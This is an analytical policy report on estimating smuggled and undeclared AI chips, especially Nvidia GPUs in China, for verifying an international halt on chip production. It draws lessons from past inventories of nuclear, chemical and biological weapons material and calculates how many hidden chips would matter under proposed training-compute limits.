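The missing 50,000 GPUs, more than a third of the total, are an inventory difference, meaning the gap between the number on record and the number found in a physical count. Epoch AI estimates that they equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They could be in China, in transit, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI's simulation varies the number that reached China from zero to all 50,000.

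By early December 2026, nobody had proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. American authorities had a criminal investigation open, and Singapore was investigating whether the company had made false declarations about its servers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Singapore's authorities had questioned a former Megaspeed executive and let her go for lack of evidence. In November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion without claiming that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls.

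The company's links with China are not proof either. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing power in Southeast Asia, an unnamed source told Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary ever diverted chips. Renting chips abroad was generally legal at the time, and the rented chips can stay in Malaysia.

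Nvidia's controls failed to stop the trade even after the company became suspicious. Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on an internal block list by the summer of 2025. The Business Times, citing shipping records, reported that more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips still went to Megaspeed over the next eight months. Singapore's prime minister says the chips never entered the country. If so, inspections there could not have found them.

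### Trade records and newer evidence

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records, which is evidence independent of the prosecutions. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is consistent with smuggling, since the exporter has something to hide from Malaysian customs and the importer has little to hide from Chinese customs.

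Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons. If a server assembled in Malaysia reaches China through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may contain no AI chips. The records would also miss any smuggled servers that Chinese customs recorded as something else.

The gap can't be added to the 660,000 because the two may overlap. If Megaspeed's missing GPUs, worth about $1.7 billion, all went from Malaysia to China as recorded imports, they would make up about half of the gap. The trade data are more useful as support for the lower half of Epoch AI's range, because they suggest a large flow through a single country.

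A sudden rise in shipments to a country is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. The increase might mean smuggling, but Malaysia was also building data centers, and buyers were stocking up before a new American export rule took effect.

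Studies based on individual documents find far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illegal trade networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Together these are worth less than 1% of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese trade records. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and says its figures are almost certainly too low.

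There is no comparable estimate for 2026, though new cases have emerged. In August, Taiwan charged nine people, one of them an Nvidia employee, over 74 servers of Blackwell chips worth nearly $40 million, The Business Times reported. If each server held eight chips, as many do, they held about 600 in total.

On 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. A maker's assurance about where its chips are is weak evidence without a physical check.

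### Resold, stored and military chips

GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* notes that buyers in China can resell restricted chips without breaking Chinese law, and that purchases by research institutes appear in public records. Online listings show that a resale market exists. The three smuggling estimates do not cover lawful second-hand sales, such as a failed cloud company in Europe selling its servers. Those sales matter to a register because Nvidia's records would still list the first buyer.

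Sales totals include chips in storage but don't show which chips are running. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers had lawfully acquired about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, or 224,000 H100-equivalents. American officials have since approved sales to Chinese buyers of about 880,000 chips more powerful than the H20, mainly Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip, according to The Korea Times. An H200 has the same computing speed as an H100, so if the makers delivered them all, China would lawfully gain more capacity than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

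None of this is evidence that anyone is storing finished chips for a crisis, though the Chinese stockpile of foreign memory shows that companies will stockpile parts when they expect a ban. Comparing the number of chips sold with the number visibly running is much too imprecise to reveal a hidden stockpile. Epoch AI can't say precisely what share of the world's capacity its list of data centers covers, so the comparison would miss a warehouse holding a million H100-equivalents.

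A stockpile also needs little space. One hundred thousand H100s in servers of eight would fill 12,500 servers. If each server took up a square metre and they were stacked two high, they would cover about 6,250 square metres, less than a football pitch.

The evidence on chips held by armed forces and intelligence agencies is indirect. The Pentagon has identified some of the approved Chinese buyers as having ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times, and C4ADS found that most of the institutes in its sample had ties to the government and the defence industry. Such ties do not prove that the chips are in military computers, and neither source estimates how many are. The public supercomputers at US weapons laboratories are well documented, but none of the estimates of chip ownership has a category for intelligence agencies.

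### How searchers might find undeclared chips

Sales records are the best place to start. A maker's records can connect each serial number with its first buyer, and investigators can follow the number through server makers and resellers until they reach a declared site or somebody who can't say where the chip went. A buyer whose chips were smuggled elsewhere will hold fewer than it bought, which is how the Megaspeed gap came to light. Tracing would work better if every later sale were also recorded, and CNAS recommends that the United States require exporters to report each export, re-export and change of ownership. Tracing can show that a chip is missing, but it can't find the chip if the paper trail ends at a dissolved front company.

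Searchers can also look for the electricity that running chips use and the heat they give off. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 120 megawatts, or roughly 1.2 kilowatts per chip. Such a site is hard to conceal from a power company. Satellite images would show its cooling equipment, and archived images would show when that equipment first appeared. But a foreign government would have to get the electricity records from the state it suspects. Neither method would find chips stored in a warehouse, because they use no power.

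CNAS proposes rewarding people who report hidden chips. The rewards would be modelled on those of the American financial regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Each reward is between 10% and 30% of the penalty, so the tips led to penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. Rewards suit commercial smuggling because the brokers, drivers and customers involved are in it for money. They would work less well against a government that hid its own chips, because it would use people with security clearances, who could face prison for talking.

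Intelligence agencies could intercept communications or recruit sources, and CNAS wants the American agencies to give chip smuggling a high priority. More money for ordinary investigators would help too. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million on three reported deals, more than double the $55 million annual enforcement budget of the Commerce Department's export bureau. Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate, which would probably be higher if governments spent more on investigations.

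A newer idea is to look for evidence in the AI models themselves. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claims that the starting values of a model's weights form a pattern that depends on the GPU, and that traces of it survive training. In posts on X reported by Blaze Media, he says he found traces of Nvidia Blackwell chips in the newest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Others need to check this before anyone relies on it. Even if he is right, the pattern wouldn't show where the chips were, and a trace could come from a chip rented outside China. A White House adviser has said that Moonshot used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Standard.

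### Why scattered chips are harder to find

If a state divided 100,000 hidden H100s among 100 sites, each site would need only about 1.2 megawatts, roughly as much as a small factory. Analysts could not identify sites this small from their cooling equipment, and electricity records would show thousands of ordinary businesses with similar loads.

Scattering the chips makes it more likely that some will be discovered, though, because more sites mean more people, deliveries and rental contracts. If each site independently has a 10% chance of being exposed, a single large site has a 90% chance of staying secret, but the chance that 100 small sites all stay secret is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Searchers would almost certainly learn that hidden chips exist, but on average they would find only ten sites, and 90,000 of the chips would still be missing.

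The state could also explain away those ten. A room with 1,000 unlisted chips may belong to a smuggler or a careless university, and the state might not have known about it. The people who work there may not know the chips are undeclared, so they would have nothing to report. Small finds would therefore be weak evidence of deliberate cheating by the state unless they had something in common, such as the same buyer.

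### What a halt would change

Once the last unfinished chips had shipped after a halt, smugglers could no longer divert new chips on their way from the factory, but they could still buy or steal old ones. A smaller cutoff has already begun in Southeast Asia. By early December 2026, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to GZERO Media. This closes a suspected smuggling route for new chips but does not recover any that had already disappeared from those countries.

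The risk of undetected smuggling would be highest in the weeks around the halt. The draft treaty allows 120 days for the first register. A chip moved from Malaysia to China during that time would be missing from Malaysia's first list, so inspectors there would find nothing wrong. Only the maker's records could expose the move. If the chip moved after the first register, Malaysia's list would include a chip that was no longer there.

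Hidden stocks would also shrink if their owners used them. At a failure rate of 9% a year, 62% of the chips would still work after five years. Owners could not replace failed chips with newly made ones, and Nvidia would probably not service smuggled chips. A state that stored its chips would keep more of its hidden capacity, because chips in a warehouse would wear out much more slowly.

The number of hidden chips would be easier to estimate if the stock were fixed. Smuggling cases often become public long after investigators learn of them. Epoch AI notes a long gap in the Supermicro case between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to the front company and the indictment. While production continues, new smuggling adds to the total as old cases come to light. After a halt, the delayed cases would still surface, but the total would stay roughly the same.

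Investigators could then use a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For chips, serial numbers would do the job of the marks:

hidden chips ≈ (found by method A × found by method B) ÷ found by both

Suppose that sales records lead to 2,000 undeclared chips and informants lead to 1,000, with 200 serial numbers on both lists. The estimated total is 2,000 × 1,000 ÷ 200, or 10,000 hidden chips, of which searchers have found 2,800. This method would replace the borrowed detection rate with a measured one. It works best when no chips enter or leave the hidden stock between the two searches, which a halt would make much easier to achieve.

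The estimate would probably still be too low. If informants' tips guided the search of the sales records, the lists would overlap too much and the estimate would shrink. It would also leave out chips in a sealed military site that neither method could reach.

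## What inventories of closed weapons programmes have shown

Nobody has counted a fixed stock of AI chips, but inspectors have tried to count nuclear, chemical and biological stocks after production had ended. Some of these counts went well, but the results depended much more on which records had survived than on whether production had stopped.

### South Africa's enriched uranium

According to the Swedish research institute SIPRI (2020), South Africa is the only country that has made nuclear weapons and then given them up. It built six devices from highly enriched uranium, closed the plant that made the uranium in February 1990, and melted down the weapons' cores. In 1991 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That September the agency's member states asked it to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete,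 and South Africa submitted the inventory in October.

The inspectors could do this by reconstructing what the plant had made. Natural uranium contains about 0.71% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a small product stream with more uranium-235 and a large waste stream with less, known as tails. None of the uranium-235 disappears, so

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in tails

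South Africa first offered only the plant's operating records. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the inspectors asked for more and received the accounts, the records of a second enrichment plant, the history of uranium imports, and figures for electricity consumption since 1980. They checked a random sample of the records and studied periods when output had risen or fallen. The records agreed with one another and with the declared output over fifteen years. But the uranium-235 figures did not balance, and the agency reported an "apparent discrepancy" without publishing its size.

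The tails were the probable cause. The plant's managers had never measured this depleted uranium carefully because they thought it was nearly worthless. Thomas Cochran (1994) reports in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* that the plant had left about 370,000 kilograms of tails containing 0.456% uranium-235 on average, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. Across all the tails, that error amounts to about 263 kilograms of uranium-235, which Cochran reckoned would be enough for nearly five bombs of the Hiroshima type.

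South African officials said the discrepancy was less than a fifth of the uncertainty, which was 526 kilograms at two standard errors. Cochran inferred that between 88 and 105 kilograms were missing from the balance, still more than one bomb's worth.

Inspectors made four more visits to investigate the discrepancy. They went back through particular periods of operation and shutdown, examined thousands of records, and read technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's gas mixture. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that this work greatly reduced the discrepancy. The inspectors also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given its operating history, and found the declared amount consistent with that estimate. The agency concluded that the balance was consistent within normal uncertainty, though it gave no figure for the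 remaining discrepancy. It postponed work on a similar discrepancy at the second plant, which made only low-enriched fuel.

In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspectorate, instead attributes the match to the inspectors' adding previously unreported uranium from the weapons programme. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's reports that all the weapons uranium had gone back to the civilian authority before South Africa filed its inventory.

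Outside estimates support the declared total. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) estimates that the plant produced about 990 kilograms of uranium enriched to an average of 68%, which contains 673 kilograms of uranium-235. Cochran had inferred that South Africa declared 647 to 664 kilograms.

The inventory seems to have been right even though South Africa was still hiding what the uranium had been for. In September 1992 the inspectors reported no evidence that anything was missing and did not mention a weapons programme. They had already visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where officials showed them a building and said it was an air force store and workshop. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons, and the agency later watched workers fill in two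 shafts dug for nuclear tests at the same site. A state could similarly give a complete list of its chips and lie about what it had used them to compute.

South Africa's success also involved luck. Inspection agreements of this kind required a state to keep records for only five years, but the plant still had many records going back to the mid-1970s. Even so, the work was slow. The agency made 22 inspection trips in less than two years, but it did not list South Africa among the states with no sign of undeclared nuclear material until its statement for 2010. Part of that delay was legal, because the agency gave this assurance only to states that had accepted broader inspections, which South Africa did in 2002.

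### American plutonium

The United States owned its plutonium, ran the plants, kept the books and could search any building, advantages that no foreign inspector would have. Even so, the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) reports an inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes between the records and the measured stock, the same kind of gap that Nvidia found at Megaspeed.

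| Plutonium account, 1944 to 2009 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.7 |
| Used in weapons and tests, discarded, decayed, sent abroad or otherwise removed | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Expected stock | 97.8 |
| Stock found | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.4 |

The difference of 2.4 tonnes is only 2.1% of all the plutonium the country acquired. But the IAEA assumes a state could make a bomb from 8 kilograms, so 2.4 tonnes would be enough for 300 bombs.

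*Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Energy's first public plutonium accounting in 1996, lists the likely causes of the difference between recorded and measured plutonium. Plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and machinery, workers spill it, and it is hard to measure when mixed into waste. About 68% of the difference as of 1996 arose before the late 1960s, when instruments were worse. The sites that processed the most plutonium also had the largest differences, which suggests ordinary measurement problems. The department did not rule out theft on these grounds, and says it and its contractors investigated every difference for possible theft.

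The American plutonium accounts are especially relevant to a production halt because the stock had stopped growing. Total recorded domestic production was 103.4 tonnes in both 1994 and 2009. Over those fifteen years the inventory difference still fell from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes, because workers recovered 0.4 tonnes while emptying and closing old facilities at Rocky Flats in Colorado and Hanford in Washington State. The department's estimate of plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes. Most of the increase was newly discarded material, but about 1.4 tonnes came from corrections to earlier figures, including one waste site omitted from the first report.

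Much of the plutonium still missing is probably buried. The US Department of Energy attributes 0.8 of the 0.9 tonnes missing from Rocky Flats to waste that the plant shipped to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s, whose plutonium content it understated. The explanation is plausible, but a rival government would have to take it on trust. The 1996 accounting also leaves out military losses and plutonium sent to other governments under defence agreements, which are secret.

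### Iraq's unrecorded destruction

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to destroy its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq handed over some of them, but in the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many others on its own. Iraqi officials said that Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, had ordered this. In a 1997 letter quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq told the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual records of the destruction because nobody had foreseen having to prove it.

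Inspectors were left with a calculation in which they could verify few of the numbers:

remaining weapons = made or bought − used − destroyed under supervision − destroyed in secret

UNSCOM (1999), the UN commission that inspected Iraq, acknowledged that its accounts often started from Iraq's own totals. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM could not account for about 16,000 empty chemical munitions and 550 filled with mustard gas, mainly because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret. Munitions can be counted one by one, unlike plutonium, but that did not help once Iraq had destroyed them without a list.

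For anthrax, the inspectors tried to reconstruct production as the IAEA had done in South Africa. Iraq declared 8,445 litres. UNSCOM estimated that Iraq could have made 22,000 to 39,000 litres based on the capacity of its fermenters, or 15,000 to 25,000 based on missing nutrients for growing bacteria. UNMOVIC, the next UN inspectorate, narrowed this down in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). It had information that Iraq had possessed 7,000 litres more than it declared, most likely all of it anthrax. Two sites could have produced that amount in the first half of January 1991. This would have used about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq said 167 kilograms had been lost or stolen.

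UNMOVIC concluded in March 2003 that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had survived. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq that month. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Charles Duelfer, who directed the search for the CIA, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had also destroyed its biological stockpile after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The inspectors may have been right that Iraq made more anthrax than it admitted, but they were wrong to treat material with no proof of destruction as material that probably still existed.

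That inference was reasonable given how Iraq had behaved. For four years it had denied having a biological weapons programme, until UNSCOM's evidence forced an admission in July 1995. Hussein Kamal defected the next month, and Iraq then handed over boxes of weapons documents stored at his chicken farm. Searchers also recovered a small number of old chemical munitions in 2004, which showed that Iraq's account of the destruction wasn't perfect.

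The Arms Control Association writes that the IAEA got a relatively complete picture of Iraq's nuclear programme and removed all the known weapons-usable material, whereas UNSCOM said it could not even establish a baseline for the country's biological programme. Producing material for a nuclear bomb takes large, unusual plants, but anthrax can be grown in the same kind of fermenter used to make animal vaccines.

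### Syria's repeated corrections

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, could then confirm that all the declared chemicals had gone.

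Over the following years Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times, adding facilities, agents and activities that it had left out. The organisation continued to say that it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the organisation and the UN held the Syrian government responsible, but Syria denied responsibility.

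An honest state would also have to amend its list of chips, because universities and small companies would keep finding ones they had forgotten. The number of amendments would therefore be a poor indicator of whether a state was cheating. Recording what prompted each one would be more useful. A state gives some evidence of good faith if it reports a forgotten cluster before anyone asks, but not if it adds the cluster only after inspectors find the electricity bill.

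### The dispute over existing fissile material

Diplomats have argued for three decades about halting production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium (known as fissile materials). In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, agreed to work on a treaty banning their production for weapons. It left open whether the treaty would also cover existing material.

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and India want to ban only future production, which would let them keep the material they have without opening military stores to inspectors. Pakistan wants the proposed treaty to cover existing stocks too, because it believes India's are larger and expects a ban on new production alone to make its disadvantage permanent. Some states without nuclear weapons also want existing stocks covered,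 so that the treaty shrinks arsenals as well as capping them. The conference decides by consensus, so Pakistan has been able to block the talks since 2009.

A halt in chip production would raise a similar question. China has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, and it would have much the same objection as Pakistan if an agreement stopped production but left existing chips alone. The United States might prefer such an agreement, but it would still want to know how many chips China had. A halt could therefore make existing chips easier to count and also make them the main point of dispute.

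Even if a ban covers only new production, inspectors still have to examine old material, because when they find plutonium they have to determine whether it was made before or after the ban. They can do this by measuring americium, which forms as the isotope plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemists remove americium when they purify plutonium, so the amount present shows roughly how long ago the plutonium was purified. Inspectors can't date a chip this way. Its model gives only the earliest date it could have been made, so if a Chinese fab secretly kept making an Ascend design from 2025, the new chips would look as though they predated the halt. Inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers and the maker's own records.

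### What carries over to chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) is the closest existing comparison between chips and fissile material. Baker finds that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements have had no known major failures, although weaker earlier ones missed undeclared sites. He argues that, with enough preparation, AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification. But his argument concerns rules for training models on thousands of advanced chips with built-in verification features. After a halt, the whole stock would be old chips without these features, which are harder to verify.

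Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects. Plutonium can stay behind in pipes, and two careful measurements of the same drum of waste can disagree, but a rack holds a whole number of chips, such as 72. Most of the American inventory difference therefore has no direct equivalent for chips. The best precedent for counting chips is a minor part of the South African inspection, in which inspectors compared identification numbers on the surviving weapon parts with the log books kept when the weapons were built and found that they matched.

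AI chips are also better documented than past weapons programmes were. UNSCOM struggled partly because it lacked evidence from Iraq's former foreign suppliers, whereas a handful of firms make nearly all AI chips and have invoices for them. At the growth rate of late 2026, about 85% of the world's computing capacity would be less than two years old at the time of a halt. The American plutonium accounts, by contrast, start in 1944, and most of the gap between recorded and measured stocks came from the first 25 years or so.

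Chip inspectors could use electricity records as the IAEA did. Suppose a data center used a steady 120 megawatts in the year before a halt, enough for about 100,000 H100s, and its owner declares 80,000. The owner would have to explain what the other 24 megawatts had powered. This method also works for chips now in storage, as long as they once ran at a site whose old electricity bills survive.

Waste could cause as much trouble for chips as it did for uranium. Investigators who reconstruct a fab's output from its wafers need to know its yield, the share of dies that work. A fab that made a million dies and reported a yield of 50% when it was really 55% would have 50,000 undeclared working dies, equal to a tenth of its declared output. Like the South African tails, defective dies have little value, so a fab may not have kept good records of them. Chipmakers would need to start keeping those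 records and the rejected dies well before a halt.

Chip owners could easily repeat Iraq's mistake by scrapping broken chips without witnesses. Inspectors would later be unable to tell scrapped chips from hidden ones, and suspicious governments would assume the missing chips were hidden. An agreement could avoid this at little expense by requiring owners to keep broken chips until an inspector had recorded their serial numbers.

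Estimates based on capacity need the same caution. The upper estimate of Iraq's anthrax production was more than four times the declared amount because it assumed that Iraq had used its fermenters as fully as possible. Calculating how many Ascend chips SMIC could have made would also give an upper limit, so the difference between that limit and China's declaration would not be a count of hidden chips.

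Several conditions that helped nuclear inspectors do not exist for chips. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Inspectors in South Africa took environmental samples from buildings and the ground around them. Biological inspectors in Iraq found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant years after production had stopped. AI chips leave no comparable traces in a room after they are removed, and the remaining power cables and cooling pipes could have served any computer.

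AI chips also differ from plutonium in who owns them. Until 1964 American law required the government to own all plutonium in the country, so investigators could start from the government's own sites. Private companies have owned AI chips from the beginning, and because owning them is normal, an undeclared server in a hospital would probably be an oversight, unlike an undeclared kilogram of plutonium, which would be a scandal anywhere.

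The American accounts give some idea of how much work small holders would be. Industry, universities and other institutions had small amounts of plutonium in sealed devices, for uses such as calibrating instruments. Between 1999 and 2009 a government programme recovered about 800 of these devices from roughly 200 places. Together they contained a little over 14 kilograms of plutonium, or about 0.015% of the national stock. Collecting them took a decade even though the owners did not want them and had no reason to hide them.

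Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a less useful precedent than their reputation suggests. Baker describes how the two countries counted each other's weapons with satellites and, under the later treaties, with declarations and inspections as well. But most of those treaties limited weapons that were ready to launch and generally did not count warheads in storage. That made verification much easier, because missile silos and submarines are large enough to show up in satellite images. An agreement on AI chips would have to cover stored chips, because they need only a server, power and cooling to be used.

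## How many uncounted chips would matter

An inventory only needs to be precise enough to enforce the limit it supports. For nuclear material, the IAEA sets the required precision with a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing before it can go into a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and for depleted uranium it is 20 tonnes.

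*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that people often mistake a significant quantity for the minimum amount of material a bomb needs. The unit allows for material lost in manufacturing and depends on assumptions about the bomb maker. The U.S. Department of Energy makes different assumptions and uses 4 kilograms of plutonium. The choice affects inspection costs, because inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits. Moore estimates that the IAEA would need about twice as many inspections if it also adopted 4 kilograms.

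There is no agreed significant quantity for AI chips, but the training limits in proposed agreements make it possible to calculate one.

### How much training a hidden stock could do

The number of operations in a training run is

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at top speed. At an assumed utilisation of 35%, it performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. In the same time, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The median estimate of smuggled capacity in China at the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100s, which would perform about 2 × 10²⁷.

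The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A group of 100,000 H100s would take 167 days to match it, and a group of 660,000 would take 25 days. Newer models may have used more, since companies often keep the figure secret and the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set number of operations. The limit is 10²⁴ in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in Aguirre's proposal and one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The table shows how many H100s could reach each limit in 100 days, and their share of a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents.

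| Operations in one training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 330 | 0.0008% |
| 10²⁵ | 3,300 | 0.008% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 167,000 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁷ | 330,000 | 0.8% |

If a significant quantity is the number of chips that could break the limit in 100 days, then 660,000 hidden H100s would be two significant quantities under the loosest limit and about 2,000 under the strictest. Subtracting the declared chips from the estimated world total could not reveal even one significant quantity under the loosest limit, because the estimate may be wrong by millions of chips.

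The number of uncounted chips that would matter depends on the assumptions, as it does with plutonium. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheater would train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, and reach 50% utilisation. Each chip would then do almost three times as much work, and about 120 H100s could do 10²⁴ operations in 100 days.

A cheater with more time also needs fewer chips. At 35% utilisation, 10²⁴ operations take about 33,000 H100-days, or 330 chips for 100 days or 1,000 for 33 days. If a state removed 400 H100s from a declared site the day after one of the draft treaty's 90-day updates, it could finish a forbidden run in 84 days, before the next update was due. To catch this, inspectors would have to visit more often or watch the exits continuously.

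### What the calculation leaves out

Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, so a state would have to gather them or link them over long distances. It could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 chips, the size that Scher and Thiergart worry about. Slow connections between sites would lower utilisation. If utilisation fell from 35% to 15%, a 100-day training run would take about 233 days.

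At about 1.2 kilowatts each, 660,000 H100s would need roughly 790 megawatts. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so an equivalent stock that included many Blackwells would need less. The largest known AI data center in mid-2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI. A stock of 660,000 H100s in one place would be very hard to hide. But 330 H100s need only about 400 kilowatts, so power is little obstacle to a small violation.

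A hidden stock would probably contain chips of different speeds. If a developer split the work evenly among them, the fast chips would sit idle until the slow ones finished. An agreement could set a separate quantity for each type of chip, as the IAEA does for nuclear materials. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, 330 H100s correspond to about 130 Blackwells, 2,200 H20s or, at Epoch AI's conversion rate, 1,050 A100s.

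The calculation assumes that every hidden chip works on one training run. Developers also need chips for experiments and for inference (running finished models). Both uses have become more important as companies train models to reason at length and deploy them as agents. A state that used half of its hidden chips for experiments would need twice as long for the final run.

Hidden chips could also be useful to a state that never broke the training limit. They could run copies of an existing model, or test better training methods in many small experiments. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 330,000 H100s 100 days to train today would take about 12,000 H100s the same time three years later. A significant quantity set today would then be far too high,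 which is partly why their draft also restricts AI research. The draft also bans more than 10²³ operations of further training on models that existed before the agreement, an amount that 33 H100s could do in 100 days.

### The same gap under different agreements

Under a cap on single training runs, the absolute number of hidden chips matters, and so does how many of them can work together. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to hide them. A site of that size would take more than nine years to perform 10²⁷ operations. Searching for large sites would therefore do much to enforce the loosest limits, as long as many small sites could not be combined for one training run. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a 10-megawatt site could exceed the limit in a little over three days.

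The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from one open-source classifier, which found every data center above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking cooling equipment. Running continuously, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about eleven months.

Some proposals also limit processing speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban more than 10¹⁹ operations a second, about what 10,000 H100s do at full speed, and Aguirre would ban more than 10²⁰, or about 100,000 H100s. These chip counts don't depend on how long a run lasts, because a group of chips over the limit breaks the rule as soon as it runs at full speed.

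Under a cap on each country's total capacity, the importance of hidden chips depends on their number relative to the cap. If two rivals were each allowed 10 million H100-equivalents, 100,000 hidden ones would give the cheater a 1% advantage, which the other side might tolerate. If the cap were 1 million, 100,000 hidden ones would give the cheater a 10% advantage, and 660,000 would give it 66%.

Deep cuts require the most accurate count. They look easy to verify, because inspectors can watch the owners destroy the chips, but inspectors can't watch them destroy a chip that nobody has declared. Suppose 5% of a country's chips are uncounted and it destroys 90% of the rest. What remains is

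5% + (10% × 95%) = 14.5%

If a country hides 5% of its chips and destroys 90% of the ones it declares, it keeps 14.5% of its original stock instead of 10%, and about a third of what it keeps is hidden. If it destroyed half of its declared chips, it would keep 52.5% instead of 50%, and if it destroyed 99%, it would keep almost 6% instead of 1%. To make sure that a 90% cut left no more than 11%, inspectors would have to keep the uncounted share to about 1%.

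The effect could be larger between countries with unequal stocks. Suppose one country has 29 million H100-equivalents and its rival has 4 million, close to the estimated American and Chinese shares of a stock of 40 million. If the rival has not declared 660,000 of its chips and both countries destroy 90% of their declared chips, the first keeps 2.9 million and the rival about 1 million. The first country then has about three times as many chips as its rival, down from about seven times, although both appear to have made the same cut.

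Scher and colleagues' draft agreement lets existing chips remain, and they acknowledge that this might leave little time to stop a country that broke the agreement. If governments instead decommissioned the chips and the factories, they write, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Hidden chips would remove much of that extra time, because their owner could start training without rebuilding anything.
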